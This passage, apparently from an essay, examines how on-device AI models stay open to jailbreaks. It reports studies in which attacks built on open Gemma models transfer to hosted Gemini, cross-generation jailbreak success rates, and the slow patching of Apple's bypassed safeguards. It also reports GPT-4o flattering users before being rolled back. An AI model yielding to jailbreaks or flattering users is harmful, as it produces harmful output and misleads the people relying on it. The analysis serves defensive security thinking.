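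The closest evidence on a local model and its hosted relatives concerns jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a model comply with requests it would normally refuse. *Not All Turns Matter* (2026) trained an automated attacker against Gemma 3 27B, one of Google's open models. The attacker succeeded 77 percent of the time on Gemma, 69 percent on the hosted Gemini 2.5 Flash and 70 percent on Gemini 2.5 Pro. But Gemma 3 27B is much larger than Gemini Nano. An attacker trained on models from several companies also did better on both hosted models, at 80 percent on Flash and 78 percent on Pro.

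Putting Gemini Nano on phones therefore gives attackers little extra help against Gemini, since they can already practice on Gemma and other free models. Shipping a model on devices helps attackers more when its maker has no open models, because outsiders may have no other model closely related to the hosted one to study.

Attackers can also prepare for a phone model before it ships. *One Leak Away* (Tan, Wen and colleagues, 2025) found that jailbreaks prepared on an open base model worked better on models fine-tuned from it than jailbreaks prepared on unrelated models did. In April 2026, Google let developers try two Gemma 4 models on Android ahead of Gemini Nano 4, which is based on Gemma 4. An attacker could have started looking for attacks then, though Google's later changes may have stopped some of them from working.

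### How updates reach devices

When someone discovers an attack, the maker can respond by changing the model. According to Google, every model update in Chrome is a complete new download, because the weights can differ so much between versions that sending only the changes would save little time. A new base model also needs new adapters. The setting that lets users remove the model also stops further updates, according to Android Authority's *How to remove Gemini Nano from Chrome* (2026), although many users didn't yet have that setting in May.

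On Android, the AICore service runs Gemini Nano and updates it for all the apps that use it. The phone keeps the old version alongside the new one for up to three days in case the update fails, according to a Google help page quoted in Jetstream's *オンデバイスAI「Android AICore(Gemini Nano)」とは?*. Jetstream also reported that Google moved AICore from the Play Store to Android's system services in June 2026.

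An old model version can stay in use much longer on older hardware. In 2026 Android Authority found that the Pixel 9 was limited to version 2 of Gemini Nano, while the Pixel 10 had version 3. Google may still be able to repair version 2 without replacing it, but Pixel 9 owners can't get any protection that comes only with version 3.

Apple delivers its model with the operating system, so people get a new model when they update to a version such as iOS 26.4, and some wait months to do so. Apple's *Updating prompts for new model versions* shows developers how to keep one prompt for the model in versions 26.0 to 26.3 and another for 26.4. Developers would not need both prompts if everyone updated promptly.

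RSAC's *Is That a Bad Apple in Your Pocket?* reports that researchers got past the safeguards of Apple's on-device model in 2025 and that Apple strengthened them in version 26.4, leaving people with older versions exposed. The researchers told Apple on October 15, and the update came out on March 24, 2026, according to applech2's *iOS/iPadOS 26.4やmacOS 26.4 TahoeではAppleのFoundation Modelsがアップデートされ、よりユーザーの指示に正確に従うように* (2026). Even people who installed it that day waited more than five months for the stronger safeguards.

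Replacing a model can disable attacks that its maker doesn't know about. Mitra's *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) used an automated search to build a collection of jailbreaks against each of four generations of Gemma. Between 12 and 34 percent of the attacks produced harmful answers from the model they were made for, but only 1.4 to 7.9 percent did so on the other generations.

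A newer model isn't always safer, though. Gemma 3 gave harmful answers to 34 percent of the attacks made for it, compared with 19 percent for Gemma 2 and 12 percent for Gemma 4. Mitra ran the search only three times per model and compared models of different sizes, so the ranking is tentative. Each model was also an entirely new generation, and a small correction to an existing model might leave more of the old attacks working.

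Differences between model versions also give devices some protection. For example, an attack prepared on one of Chrome's two sizes of Gemini Nano may fail on the other. But there are only a few versions, and an attacker can get a copy of each. The attacker also receives every update and can start testing the new model the same day.

### The owner who keeps the old model

Once people install an update, it protects them from attacks that others send them. A fraudster whose message hijacks the old version of an assistant has to find another message for the new version, and can't stop the victims from updating.

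An update does not stop a device owner who wants to keep using the old model. An owner who knows how to get past that model's refusals can leave the device on the old software. If they have copied the weights, as people did with Gemini Nano in 2024, they can update the device and still run the old model elsewhere.

DeepNude, a desktop app released in June 2019, used a neural network to turn photos of clothed women into fake nude images. The news site Motherboard reported on it on June 26. The next day, its anonymous maker tried to withdraw the app completely. The maker took it offline, saying that people were too likely to misuse it, and promised not to release another version.

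The maker could stop selling DeepNude but couldn't disable the copies people already had, which ran on their own computers. The maker acknowledged that some would probably be shared online, and they were. Other programmers also published their own versions. GitHub removed several of these in July, but anyone who had already downloaded one could keep using it and pass it on. Withdrawing the app stopped casual users from getting it from its official site, but did little to protect a woman whose acquaintance already had a copy.

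A host can withdraw a model from everyone. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and users soon complained that it flattered them and agreed with whatever they said. OpenAI began restoring the previous version three days later and finished in about a day. Users didn't have to install anything, and those who liked the flattering version couldn't keep it. They did keep the text it had already written, just as DeepNude's users would have kept their pictures if DeepNude had been a hosted service.

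A maker can keep the ability to update part of a product for everyone at once by running that part on a server. Under Apple's NeuralHash plan, the secret check would have stayed on Apple's servers, so Apple could have replaced it for everyone as soon as someone learned to fool it. Apple can likewise replace the image generator it runs on its servers today. Apple also notes that developers who build prompts into an app must release a new version to change them, and that keeping the prompts on a server gives the most flexibility.

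The part on the server has to do work that the device can't do alone. Deng and colleagues found four apps that downloaded their model from a server each time they needed it. The developers could stop sending the model at any time, but a device owner who had saved a copy would still have it.
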